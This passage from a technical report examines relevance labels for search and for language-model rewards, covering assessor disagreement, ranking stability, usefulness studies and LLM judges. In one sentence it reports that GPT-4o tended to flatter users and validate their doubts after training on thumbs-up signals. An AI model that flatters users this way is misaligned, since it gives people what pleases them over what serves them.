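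Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, worked at a larger scale. For the TREC-4 collection, two more assessors re-judged up to 200 relevant and 200 irrelevant texts per request. For TREC-6, assessors at the University of Waterloo independently judged more than 13,000 texts.

Parry and colleagues repeated her study on the 2019 collection, which has short passages and no narratives. They assigned two of eight academics who work on search to each of the 43 requests. These assessors re-judged every passage that the original assessor had found at least related to the request, plus a sample of the irrelevant ones. Each person judged about 1,125 request-passage pairs.

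| Study | Requests | Agreement | Effect on system ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton | 48 | Overlap 0.30 | Same order for three search methods |
| Burgin | 100 | Overlap 0.40 or 0.49 | No noticeable difference on average for six ways of representing documents |
| Voorhees, TREC-4 | 49 | Overlap 0.30 or 0.36 | Kendall's tau 0.89 or 0.94 |
| Voorhees, TREC-6 | 50 | Overlap 0.33 | Stable for 74 systems |
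| Parry and colleagues | 43 | Identical grades from all three assessors, 0.15 | Kendall's tau 0.88 to 0.90 |

The table gives two figures where the sources differ. Saracevic reports an overlap of 0.40 for Burgin and 0.30 for Voorhees's TREC-4 study, while Parry and colleagues list 0.49 and 0.36. One likely reason is the number of assessors compared at once. Saracevic notes that overlap falls with each added assessor, because a text counts only if all of them accept it. If a third assessor accepts 15 of the 20 rice texts that A and B both accept, plus five that neither accepts, the overlap drops from 0.44 to 15/50, or 0.30.

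Parry and colleagues' 0.15 isn't comparable with the other figures in its column. They use "overlap" to mean the share of all judged texts to which the original assessor and both new ones gave exactly the same grade out of four. Voorhees used the definition given above, dividing the number of texts that all assessors called relevant by the number that at least one did. Lesk and Salton's figure and Burgin's must also leave out the texts that everyone rejected. Both collections had more than 1,200 documents, most of them irrelevant to any one request, so counting those texts would have made agreement far higher.

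When they reduced the four grades to two, all three assessors gave the same label to between 45 and 48% of texts, depending on the group of requests. The two new assessors alone agreed on 71 to 89%, so modern assessors may not disagree much more than Voorhees's did. But kappa between the two new assessors was only 0.34 to 0.47 with two grades and 0.19 to 0.27 with four. By the textbook's standard, values this low are a dubious basis for an evaluation.

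Yet the system rankings hardly moved when the labels changed. A tau of 0.89 means that about 5.5% of system pairs swap places. Voorhees compared 33 systems on TREC-4, so about 29 of the 528 pairs would swap. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide on the same line of work, gives a mean tau of 0.938, or about 16 swaps. Cleverdon had found something similar for his Cranfield collection. In *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests*, he reranked nineteen indexing methods using three new sets of labels, and each new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.921 with the original.

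### Where the disagreement comes from

Parry and colleagues asked their assessors to write down what they thought each person wanted, which shows how two careful people reached different labels. One request was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", dysarthria being a speech disorder. One assessor imagined the brother or sister of someone with cerebral palsy, who wanted to know what to expect in the future. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions. This assessor rejected nearly every text that didn't name specific types. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two assessors, was 0.06 for this request, close to the level of agreement expected by chance.

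For another request, "is cdg airport in main paris", about Charles de Gaulle airport, both assessors looked for a distance or travel time and agreed on what a perfect answer would look like. They disagreed on what counted as partly relevant. One accepted passages on the cost and other details of getting to the airport, while the other required at least a statement of where the airport is. Kappa was 0.08.

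A narrative would specify who is asking about dysarthria, but for the airport question the assessors needed a rule on whether partial answers such as "CDG is near Paris" count. Under the narrow test this one probably would, since it does answer the question.

Other disagreements came from the texts. In nine cases a new assessor gave the top grade to a passage that the original assessor had called irrelevant. Some of these passages referred to their subject only as "it" or "they". One passage retrieved for "do goldfish grow" never mentioned goldfish by name, so an assessor who assumed "it" meant a goldfish would consider the passage a perfect answer. Assessors from outside the United States also had trouble with requests about American matters. One request, "dog day afternoon meaning", could be about a phrase or a film.

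To test the effect of narratives, Parry and colleagues then chose three requests with low, middling and high agreement. They gave half of the assessors one narrative for each request and the other half a different one. Kappa rose from the low-agreement request to the middling one by 24% in one group and 46% in the other. From the middling request to the high-agreement one, it fell by 8% in one group and rose by 19% in the other. They conclude that a fixed narrative reduces ambiguity, but that the wording of the request matters most, whichever narrative assessors see. Because the experiment used only three requests and the percentages compare those requests rather than labels made with and without a narrative, it can't show how much agreement a developer would gain by writing narratives.

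Strict rules and training can produce high agreement. For *KuaiSearch* (2026), a dataset of shopping searches, three people with industry experience studied written guidelines before labelling whether products matched searches. They agreed on 93% of labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. Judging whether a product matches a search is easier than judging whether a passage meets an unstated medical need, so part of the difference in agreement may come from the task.

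Assessors can agree and still be wrong, because people who follow the same bad rule will give the same labels. When assessors disagree, Thomas and colleagues point out, the disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. To check which labels are right, a researcher needs labels from a searcher who actually needed the information.

### Why system rankings hold up

A simple model explains how unreliable labels can produce reliable rankings. Suppose the score of system *s* on request *t*, using the labels of assessor *a*, has three parts:

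$$\text{score} = q_{s,t} + b_{a,t} + e_{a,s,t}$$

The first part, *q*, is the quality of the system's results for that request. The second, *b*, is the effect of the assessor's general strictness, which raises or lowers every system's score equally. The third, *e*, is the effect of any label that happens to favour one system over another. Subtracting one system's score from another's removes *b*. If the differences in *e* are independent from request to request, with standard deviation σ, averaging over *n* requests reduces that standard deviation to σ/√n.

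For example, suppose that changing the assessor typically shifts the gap between two systems by 0.10 on a single request. Over 50 requests, the average gap typically shifts by only 0.10/√50, or about 0.014. A system that leads by 0.03 on average would usually still lead with a different assessor, but a 0.03 lead on a single request would be almost no evidence that it is better.

The studies fit this account. Burgin found no noticeable differences on average but many on individual requests. Wallis and Thom, in a 1996 study that Saracevic also reviews, used only seven requests, and the order of their two search methods changed depending on which labels were used, even though agreement was fairly high at 48%. Lesk and Salton offered a further explanation. Their assessors disagreed mostly about texts far down the list, which most measures weight less than those at the top. The texts at the top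 were easier to judge because they closely resembled the request.

An assessor's strictness does, however, affect absolute scores, because nothing cancels it out. Voorhees warns in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that a system's absolute score changes when the assessor changes.

Rankings can also change when assessors' errors are not independent. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Carterette and Soboroff in which systematic assessor errors changed the ranking of systems even though most individual labels still agreed. For instance, if every assessor is generous to long texts, systems that favour long texts gain on every request, and adding more requests will not average out the bias.

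Changing what counts as relevant can also change which systems rank best. In a 2001 study of web search, Voorhees had assessors separate highly relevant pages from merely relevant ones. The systems best at finding highly relevant pages were not the ones best at finding relevant pages in general. Stable rankings are therefore evidence that chance differences between assessors do little harm, but the definition of relevance and the boundaries between grades still need care.

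### A ceiling set by human disagreement

If two people disagree about what is relevant, no search system can satisfy both completely. In the rice example, we can treat the 35 texts B marked relevant as search results and A's labels as correct. A marked 20 of those 35 relevant, so B's precision, the share of returned texts that are relevant, is 0.57. A marked 30 texts relevant in total, so B's recall, the share of relevant texts that are returned, is 20 out of 30, or 0.67. These scores would be mediocre for a search system, even though B is a person who read every text.

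Voorhees estimated from her TREC labels that the practical upper bound was 65% precision at 65% recall, the level at which people agreed with each other. NIST's *What is going on here?*, a slide on why TREC scores had stopped improving, lists this ceiling as one reason. But Cormack and Grossman (2017) cite reports of systems scoring well above it on both measures. Those systems used relevance feedback, in which a reviewer labels documents during the search and the system adjusts to the labels. A system that learns from one reviewer can match that reviewer's judgments better than a second person would.

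Parry and colleagues estimated a similar ceiling for the 2019 collection. They ranked the texts for each request by the average grade from their new assessors and scored the ranking against the original labels. This ranking reached an nDCG of 0.81 over the first ten texts. The best search systems, which used large language models or imitated them, scored between 0.78 and 0.80 in 2025. Parry and colleagues suggest that a system scoring above 0.81 may simply have learned the habits of the original assessors. The human score was uncertain by about 0.05 either way, so the exact ceiling is unclear. The ceiling also applies only to the top of the list. Over the first 100 texts, the assessors found 86% of the relevant ones and the best systems found 67%.

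The systems closest to the ceiling were also among the least stable. When Parry and colleagues replaced the original labels with the new ones, keyword-matching systems mostly kept their ranks. Language-model rankers, and smaller models trained to imitate them, changed rank the most. Some language-model rankers often swapped places with other neural systems even when their scores differed widely.

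One explanation is overfitting. Researchers have used this collection hundreds of times to choose between models, including those that other models learn from, so its particular labels may have influenced the whole family. Parry and colleagues also suggest that rankers built on GPT-4o rely too much on the order they are given, because these rankers lost places when they reordered the results of a keyword search but were steadier when they started from better results. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained to avoid that weakness, often gained places under the new labels. The evidence doesn't show how much each explanation contributes, but the second accounts for the GPT-4o results without any overfitting.

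### Rewards for single answers

Search evaluation suggests that relevance labels are least reliable when used one answer at a time, which is how a reward uses them. In the rice example, a reward based on A's labels would give nothing to 15 of the 35 texts (43%) that B found relevant. If the person asking is more like B, they would have been glad to see those texts.

Some of the protection carries over to training with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, so an assessor's general strictness cancels out as it does between search systems. Errors that are independent from question to question also partly cancel over a long training run, since every question adjusts the same model. But errors within a question don't average out. If a model writes two answers about dysarthria, one describing daily life with the condition and one listing its types, which one is judged more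 relevant depends on whether the assessor pictured a worried relative or a medical reader. Training then favours that answer for both readers. Selecting the highest-scoring answers makes such errors worse, because an answer can score highest because of an error in its favour.

Averaging several labels for each answer reduces the random part of the error. With three assessors it falls by a factor of √3, or about 42%, at three times the cost. When the assessors have different needs in mind, the average instead estimates the share of people an answer would satisfy. Verhoeff and colleagues proposed early on that search systems should rank texts by this share. For the dysarthria question, this average would reward an answer that names the types and explains each one in plain language, since both readers could use it.

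Another option is to ask assessors which of two answers is more relevant. Reward models are usually trained on labels of this form. Rees and Schultz reported that their groups agreed almost perfectly on the relative order of documents, though they often disagreed about individual labels. But their judges all had the same research project in mind. The two people who read the dysarthria request differently would probably order the answers differently too, so comparisons still need a narrative when the question is ambiguous.

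Whichever kind of label a developer collects, it is worth having two people label the same few hundred answers before training a scorer on them. Their level of agreement is a rough ceiling for the scorer. If the scorer later agrees with one person much more than the other person does, it has probably learned the first person's habits, and further gains on those labels don't justify giving it more weight in the reward.

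## Testing whether relevance labels predict usefulness

Before building a scorer on relevance labels, a developer needs evidence that texts labeled more relevant are more useful to their readers. Search researchers have looked for this evidence by watching people use better and worse search systems and, more recently, by measuring how much a passage improves a language model's answer.

### People using better and worse search systems

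Most studies with people score search results using stored relevance judgments, then check whether people do better with the higher-scoring results. The usual score is average precision. Researchers calculate the precision of the list down to each relevant text, then average these values over all the relevant texts in the collection, counting zero for each one the system missed.

Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, first tested several ways of weighting words on 14 old TREC requests. The best one, a variant of the Okapi formula, raised average precision by 81% over a standard baseline. Twelve librarians and twelve graduate students then searched newspaper articles for six new requests, three with each system, with 20 minutes per request. Each request asked for as many instances of something as they could find, such as countries that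 import Cuban sugar. The articles they saved covered 33% of the known instances with the baseline and 39% with Okapi. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.226), and all of it came from the sugar request.

The result is weaker evidence against relevance scores than it looks. On the six new requests, Okapi's average precision was only 17.6% higher than the baseline's, and the searchers' own results were 18.2% better with Okapi. That average gain was about as large as the scores predicted, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The results for individual requests count more against the scores. For a request about declining birth rates, Okapi's average precision was four times the baseline's, yet people did no better with it. For two others, Okapi scored lower than the baseline, but people did no worse with it.

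Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, tried factual questions instead. They again used 24 people and six questions, with systems whose average precision was 0.27 and 0.35. People did not answer significantly more questions with the higher-scoring system.

One possible explanation was that the systems were too similar. Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, therefore built result lists with average precision from 0.55 to 0.95 and had 30 people search for 50 topics. The time people took to find one relevant document did not correlate with average precision. A second task gave people five minutes to find as many relevant documents as possible, and accounts of the result differ. In lecture slides, Scholer (2012) reports no correlation, while Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues (2008),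 in *The Good and the Bad System*, describe a small improvement.

Scholer's slides also point out that average precision has a recall component, which may explain the first result. Suppose five documents are relevant. One system lists them in places 1 to 5, for an average precision of 1. Another lists them in places 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9, for an average precision of

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(1 + \frac{2}{6} + \frac{3}{7} + \frac{4}{8} + \frac{5}{9}\right) = 0.56$$

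Someone who needs only one document finds it at the top of both lists. Even with perfect labels, the score would not predict how long this person takes.

Al-Maskari and colleagues found a much clearer link. They gave three search engines the same interface and, for each of 56 TREC topics, kept the engines with the highest and lowest average precision. Fifty-six students each searched on eight topics, four with the better engine and four with the worse one, without knowing which they were using. The students wrote their own queries and had seven minutes per topic.

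| Average per topic | Worse engine | Better engine |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Relevant documents saved | 2.21 | 3.37 |
| Minutes to first relevant document | 1.83 | 1.47 |
| Queries typed | 4.09 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 4 | 2.04 | 2.34 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but the engines' average precision differed fourfold, far more than in the two studies from Hersh's group. When Al-Maskari and colleagues looked only at the topics where the engines differed least in relative terms, by about 30%, the difference in documents saved disappeared. Turpin and Hersh's two systems also differed by 30%.

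The measure of success is also partly circular. The table counts a saved document only if TREC's assessors had judged it relevant, so the labels help define the outcome they are supposed to predict. By this count, people saved 52% more documents with the better engine. The advantage falls to 34% if every saved document is counted.

Satisfaction was harder to predict than the number of documents saved. Across the 112 combinations of topic and engine, the correlation between satisfaction and average precision was only 0.12. The correlation with the precision of the first 200 results was 0.36, which accounts for only 13% of the variation in satisfaction.

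Other researchers have reported stronger correlations. In a 2007 study by Huffman and Hochster, summarized by Al-Maskari and colleagues, seven people judged the first three results for 200 queries from a Google log, and more relevant results were associated with greater satisfaction. In 2005 Allan and colleagues had 33 people search for information on 45 topics using result lists whose quality was controlled. People found significantly more facts when the lists' quality score rose from 0.50 to 0.80 and from 0.90 to 0.98, but improvements from 0.80 to 0.90 made no significant difference. Thomas and colleagues cite several laboratory studies in which standard measures correlated well with people's own ratings.

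So a large gain in relevance usually helps people, but a small one may not, partly because people can make up for poor results. In the table above, they typed more queries when the engine was worse, and anyone can skip a useless result and read the next. A language model usually gives one answer, so its user has less room to compensate. An irrelevant answer may hurt the user more than an irrelevant search result, although none of these studies tested that.

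### Relevance and usefulness as separate labels

The experiments above compare whole lists of results, so the weak links could come from the labels or from the formula that combines them. In *When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2016) had people carry out search tasks in a laboratory and rate how useful the results were and how satisfied they felt. Outside assessors labelled the same results for relevance. A measure based on the searchers' usefulness ratings correlated better with satisfaction than one based on the assessors' relevance labels.

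Some of that advantage is expected because the same people gave the usefulness and satisfaction ratings. But Mao and colleagues also found that outside assessors could label usefulness when they saw more of the search context, so part of the gap between relevance and usefulness comes from what assessors can see. A developer can easily narrow it by showing assessors the whole conversation instead of just the last question. For example, if someone has already mentioned that the rice is a week old, the assessor can tell that a storage time alone isn't enough to decide whether to eat it.

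### A language model as the reader

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the utility of a passage to a language model as the accuracy of the model's answer with the passage minus its accuracy without it:

$$u(d; \mathcal{L}, q) = \text{Acc}(\mathcal{L}(q, d)) - \text{Acc}(\mathcal{L}(q, \varnothing))$$

Here *d* is the passage, *q* is the question, 𝓛 is the model, and ∅ means the model gets no passage. Accuracy is 1 if a correct answer appears anywhere in the model's response and 0 otherwise, so utility is 1, 0 or -1.

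Suppose two models answer the rice question, for which the correct answer is three days. Without a passage, model A answers "ten days" and model B answers "three days".

| Passage | A's answer | Utility for A | B's answer | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-safety note giving three days | Three days | 1 | Three days | 0 |
| Guide to cooking rice | Ten days | 0 | Three days | 0 |
| Forum post giving ten days | Ten days | 0 | Ten days | -1 |

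Both the note and the forum post pass the narrow test of whether a text would answer the question if it were true. The note helps only model A, because model B already answers correctly without it. The forum post helps neither model and misleads model B. Utility can also take fractional values when several answers are sampled. If a model is right in three of ten tries without a passage and nine of ten with it, the passage's utility is 0.6.

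Zhang and colleagues used factual questions to measure utility for four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. On two datasets, Natural Questions (from Google searches) and part of MS MARCO (from Bing searches), only about half of the passages that people had marked as evidence had positive utility for a given model.

That figure makes human labels look worse than they are, because a passage can't have positive utility if the model already answers correctly without it. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, answered 25% of the Natural Questions correctly with no passage. If the marked passages are spread evenly over the questions, about a quarter of them could not have helped this model, and about two thirds of the rest did.

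In some of the remaining failures, the model may have had trouble reading the passage. The marked passages that helped a model had lower perplexity than those that did not, meaning that the model found their wording more predictable. Some unmarked passages also helped a model. When Zhang and colleagues read these passages, they found most of them useful, and they suggest that the original annotators had never seen them. Those cases are gaps in the labels and provide little evidence about relevance itself.

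The researchers then gave the models different sets of passages. On Natural Questions, two of the models reached these accuracies:

| Passages given | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 35% |
| First 20 search results | 58% | 64% |
| Passages marked by people | 70% | 74% |
| Search results and marked passages together | 61% | 67% |
| Only those with positive utility for this model | 80% | 82% |

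The last row is an upper limit, because the researchers chose its passages by checking which ones led the model to a correct answer. The row above it is more informative, because it shows that adding 20 search results to the marked passages lowered Llama's score by nine percentage points, even though the marked passages were all still there.

Human labels were also more useful than labels made for a different model. Llama scored 76% with search results that had positive utility for Llama, 70% with the passages people had marked, and 64 to 66% with results chosen for one of the Qwen models. Part of the last drop follows from the definition, since no passage has positive utility on a question that the Qwen model already answers correctly, even if Llama gets it wrong without a passage. Still, the human labels were the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which model will read a passage.

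Passages on the right subject can also lead a model to the wrong answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025) gives the example "Who sings does he love me with Reba?" The search returned three passages about Reba McEntire's duets. Gemma2-9B correctly named Linda Davis when given the first passage, but with the other two it named people who had sung different songs with McEntire. All three passages are topically relevant, but only the first passes the narrow test.

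Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata define utility differently, as the average of accuracy (0 or 1) and the degree to which the passage supports the model's answer (from 0 to 1). Their formula does not subtract how well the model does without the passage, so the food-safety note would get close to 1 for both models in the rice example. That suits a developer who wants sources a user can check. But the forum post would get about 0.5, because it fully supports the wrong answer the model gave after reading it. A passage that did not support the model's correct answer would also get about 0.5. To make accuracy count for more, they add a second training objective that uses accuracy alone.

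A person reads the answer that the model then writes, so the matching measure would be how much better people do their task with the answer than without it. A developer could give half of a group the answer about rice, ask everyone whether they would eat Sunday's leftovers on Tuesday, and compare how many in each half decide correctly. This takes far too long for every training answer, but the developer could use a small sample to check a score that is quicker to compute.

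### A procedure for checking a score

Thomas and colleagues set out how to make such a check. Developers close the gap between a system and the evaluation by raising the system's score, but a higher score does nothing to close the second gap, between the evaluation and what people want. For example, links between pages are extremely helpful in web search, but several teams in the early years of TREC's web track concluded that links were no help in ranking pages. The track's tasks and relevance criteria did not resemble what people did on the web.

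The first step is to define the target so that an independent researcher could apply the definition consistently. Thomas and colleagues recommend collecting clear good and bad examples, starting with the bad ones, and deciding in advance how to treat ambiguous cases. For an on-topic score, the target can be the narrow test, including its rule that correcting a mistaken question counts as relevant. The six replies to the rice question are the first examples.

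The developer next checks whether the scores are reliable by running the same evaluation twice, then making changes that shouldn't matter, such as writing "72 hours" for "three days", and seeing how far the scores move. If rewording moves a score by 0.10, a gap of 0.05 between two answers is too small to show which is better. The developer should also check whether conclusions depend on how the scores are grouped. At Microsoft's search engine, Bing, the results of some experiments differed by 20% depending on whether analysts averaged by interaction, by session or by person. Reliability is necessary but not enough, because the cosine between two fixed embeddings is the same every time and can still be higher for text that repeats the question than for text that answers it.

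Even if the score agrees with some other measure, both may be wrong in the same way. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a relevance score that agrees with clicks because both respond to keywords in a page's title. The developer therefore also needs judgments by real users, and these must measure the right thing. OpenAI trained and evaluated GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from pilot users. Thomas and colleagues say the model tended to flatter users and validate their doubts because OpenAI relied on those signals too heavily. To test an on-topic score, a developer would do better to ask users "Did this reply answer your question?" than "Did you like it?"

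User judgments are scarce, so Thomas and colleagues also use controlled degradations. The developer makes a good output worse in one known way, which gives a pair where the better output is known without asking anybody. At Bing, they switched off features such as spelling correction to test relevance labels. For chat systems that answer from retrieved texts, they changed the style of answers and removed sources. Because the developer controls the damage, the test can also show how sensitive a score is. For example, a developer could add one, three and then ten sentences about tomatoes to an answer about rice and see whether the score falls steadily, drops suddenly or doesn't change.

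Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that constructed pairs have a limit. Because relevance is subjective, a user might occasionally prefer the reply that the developer made worse. Pairs are safest when no reasonable user would prefer that reply.

### Five pairs for an on-topic score

The pairs below apply this method to the rice question, using invented scores. In the first four, the user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. In the fifth, the user asks the earlier question that assumes reheating makes old rice safe.

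| Degradation | Better reply | Worse reply | Better score | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the subject | "Cooked rice keeps for three days in the fridge." | "Tomato plants need six hours of sun a day." | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Answer a neighbouring question | "Cooked rice keeps for three days in the fridge." | "Uncooked rice keeps for two years in the cupboard." | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Repeat the question | "Cooked rice keeps for three days in the fridge." | "Many people wonder how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge." | 0.80 | 0.95 |
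| Delete the answer | "Cool the rice and seal it in a box. It keeps for three days." | "Cool the rice and seal it in a box." | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Ignore the mistake | "Reheating doesn't make old rice safe, because some toxins survive it." | "When reheating old rice, add a splash of water." | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The score orders three of the five pairs correctly, a share of 0.6. Random guessing would order at least three correctly half of the time, so five pairs are far too few to judge a scorer. With 200 questions for each degradation, the standard error of a share of 0.6 is about 0.035, small enough to distinguish it from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

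Thomas and colleagues also report the average gap between the better and worse scores. Here it is 0.16, but it falls to about 0.01 without the tomato pair.

They have also used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen better reply outscores a randomly chosen worse one. For these scores it is 17 out of 25, or 0.68. This is higher than the share of correct pairs because it also compares replies from different pairs, including replies to different questions. GRPO and best-of-N selection only compare rewards for answers to the same question, so the share of correct pairs is the better guide.

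The developer should report this share separately for each degradation, because the lowest share is more informative for a reward than the average. A scorer that is right about every change of subject but wrong about every repeated question would get 50% on those two types together, yet training could push the model towards repeating questions.

The developer can also include a pair of answers that should get nearly the same score. "Cooked rice keeps for ten days in the fridge" is false, but it passes the narrow test just as the same sentence with "three days" does. A large gap between their scores would mean that the score measures something besides relevance, such as truth or familiar wording. The developer would then risk counting that quality twice when adding a separate score for it.

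Reading individual cases is still necessary when relevance labels pass these tests. Thomas and colleagues recommend looking at both agreements and disagreements, because the label treated as correct is sometimes wrong.

### When relevance and usefulness come apart

A score can measure relevance well and still predict usefulness poorly. What the developer should do then depends on which kind of mismatch is common. Suppose 200 users report whether an answer helped them, and assessors apply the narrow test to the same answers:

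| | Helped | Did not help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Not relevant | 4 | 36 | 40 |

In this sample, 56% of the relevant answers helped, compared with only 10% of the irrelevant ones. Relevance was close to necessary for usefulness but far from sufficient. A "not relevant" label is therefore strong evidence that an answer failed, but an answer labeled "relevant" is only slightly more likely to have helped than not.

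The 70 relevant answers that didn't help should be sorted by why they failed. Some may be false, some may repeat what the user already knew, and some may be too hard to follow. Making them more relevant would fix none of these problems. False answers need a truth score, redundant ones need more context about the user, and confusing ones need clearer writing.

The four answers that were labeled irrelevant but still helped are also worth reading closely. If they all correct a mistake in the question, the assessors probably forgot the rule about corrections. If there were 40 such answers instead of four, relevance would not be necessary for usefulness, and penalizing irrelevant answers would remove many that people want. The developer would have to define relevance more broadly or give it less weight.

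Relevance can matter even when its correlation with usefulness is low. If the developer had sampled only the 160 relevant answers, the labels would all be the same and couldn't predict which answers were useful, even though an irrelevant answer would almost certainly have failed. There may be a similar pattern in Al-Maskari and colleagues' results. Where average satisfaction was below 3 out of 4, its correlation with the precision of the first 200 results was 0.37. Where it was above 3, the correlation was -0.01, though only ten of the 112 combinations of topic and engine were in that group.

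If relevance is necessary but not sufficient, it makes more sense to require a minimum level of it than to keep rewarding more. Of the three answers from the start of the report, a minimum cosine of 0.70 with the question excludes only the cooking essay. The plain answer then beats the echo because its preference score is higher, and the echo's higher cosine gives it no advantage. Because echoes can pass the minimum, this method works only as long as they get lower preference scores than real answers.

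## Using language models as relevance assessors

A language model can do an assessor's job by reading a question and a text and returning a grade. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. A judge is fast enough to grade answers throughout a training run, so it is an obvious candidate for the relevance part of a reward. Search researchers have compared judges with human assessors since 2023 and still disagree about whether judges can replace humans.

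### Prompting a judge

UMBRELA, a widely used judge, is an open-source reproduction of one that Microsoft built for Bing. Its prompt gives the model a request, a passage and a 0-to-3 grading scale like the one TREC uses for passages, but no graded examples. The model has to assess what the person probably wanted, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, then return a grade.

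The question about trust conflicts with the narrow test, under which a wrong storage time is as relevant as the right one. A developer with a separate truth score should remove the question from the prompt.

UMBRELA's prompt has no narrative, so the model has to infer the information need from the request. Keller, Fröbe and Engelmann found that written descriptions of the need improve models' judgments. In *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026) included a description of the need in their prompt and tried three versions of the prompt on a tenth of their data. The version that told the model to be strict agreed best with the human labels.

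In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) used OpenAI's o1 to write rules for grading relevance. They showed it examples of each grade, asked it to explain the labels, and had it turn the explanations into a rubric covering intent, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness. Two Llama models then applied the rubric to new passages.

A judge can also compare two texts. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, asked GPT-4o which of two passages was more relevant, then asked again with the order reversed. They recorded a tie if the two replies conflicted.

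### Ranking search systems with a judge's labels

The early case for using language models as assessors came from Bing. In *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023), Microsoft researchers used feedback from real searchers to choose among prompts for a language model. With the chosen prompt, the model was about as good as human assessors at identifying the best systems and the hardest queries. Microsoft then used models instead of people for some of Bing's labels.

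TREC ran a larger public test in 2024 in its track on retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers from texts that a search system has found. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs. The organizers ranked the runs using human assessors' labels and again using UMBRELA's, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.89. They also tried two mixed procedures. In one, UMBRELA filtered the passages before people judged them, and in the other, people revised UMBRELA's labels. Neither brought the ranking closer to the fully human one than UMBRELA did alone, and the organizers concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for ranking runs.

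A tau of 0.89 is about what a second group of people would achieve. Arabzadeh and Clarke point out that when Voorhees compared two sets of human labels for TREC-6, tau was 0.90.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that the overall figure hides disagreement about the best systems. Some runs were so poor that any set of labels would rank them last, which raises tau. Among the 20 best runs, tau was only 0.51, so the judge and the human assessors disagreed about which run was better in 24% of pairs. The judge's top run ranked fifth with human labels.

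That is a serious weakness for researchers trying to show that a new system beats the best existing one. But Clarke and Dietz don't say how much a second group of people would have reordered the same 20 runs. Only 27 requests had human labels, and Parry and colleagues found that some of the strongest systems changed rank the most when people relabelled an older collection. Part of the disagreement about the top systems is probably noise that human assessors would also produce.

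### Grading single texts

A reward depends on individual labels, and language models agree with people much less on these than on system rankings. Dewan and colleagues compared language model labels with human ones on three TREC datasets. Kappa was 0.20 to 0.25 with four grades and 0.35 to 0.46 when they merged the top two grades and the bottom two. Yet with the larger Llama model, tau between the system rankings from the two sets of labels was 0.85 to 0.92.

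A judge with low kappa isn't necessarily worse than a person. Parry and colleagues' human assessors agreed with each other about as poorly on one of the same collections, though on a different mix of passages. The kind of error matters more, because a judge that always errs in the same direction will push training in that direction.

Many language models grade relevance too generously. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two TREC collections. When grading from 0 to 3, the models graded 45 to 67% of passages higher than the human assessors had and only 5 to 12% lower. Most of the inflation was moderate, as the models often gave irrelevant passages a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3.

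Larger models also do this, but to a lesser degree. Arabzadeh and Clarke report that, over three years of TREC data, UMBRELA gave 14,961 passages the lowest grade, compared with 17,376 for human assessors, and gave 3,063 the highest, compared with 2,429. Fernandes and colleagues found that every model they tried on the Brazilian court rules described earlier used "irrelevant" less often than any of the four auditors.

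GRPO would cancel inflation that raised every grade equally, but judges inflate some grades more than others. Suppose the guide to cooking rice deserves a 1 and the long post that mentions the storage time once deserves a 2. If a judge gives both a 2, the reward can't distinguish them. If all the sampled answers get a 2, the grades give GRPO no training signal for that question.

The developer also cannot find the errors by looking for grades the model was unsure of. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the average probability that a model assigned to its grade was at most 0.04 lower for passages it wrongly accepted than for passages it rightly accepted.

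A few human labels help more. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested programs that grade passages in place of a language model. Sixteen human labels per request raised the programs' agreement with NIST's assessors by 0.10 to 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The labels also removed most of the programs' bias towards high grades. They probably help because written guidelines leave open where one grade ends and the next begins. Labels also improved the prompted Claude Sonnet judges in the same experiments, but those judges still graded too high on one collection.

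Some judges make the opposite error. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) used a collection of Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted every relevant passage.

| Judge | Relevant articles accepted | Highly ranked irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90–94% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61–72% | 20–22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57–64% | 17–19% |

Llama accepted most articles, relevant or not, while the two GPT models rejected more than a quarter of the articles that human assessors had found relevant. The assessors counted an article as relevant if even one passage was relevant, so the GPT models may have missed short relevant passages in long articles.

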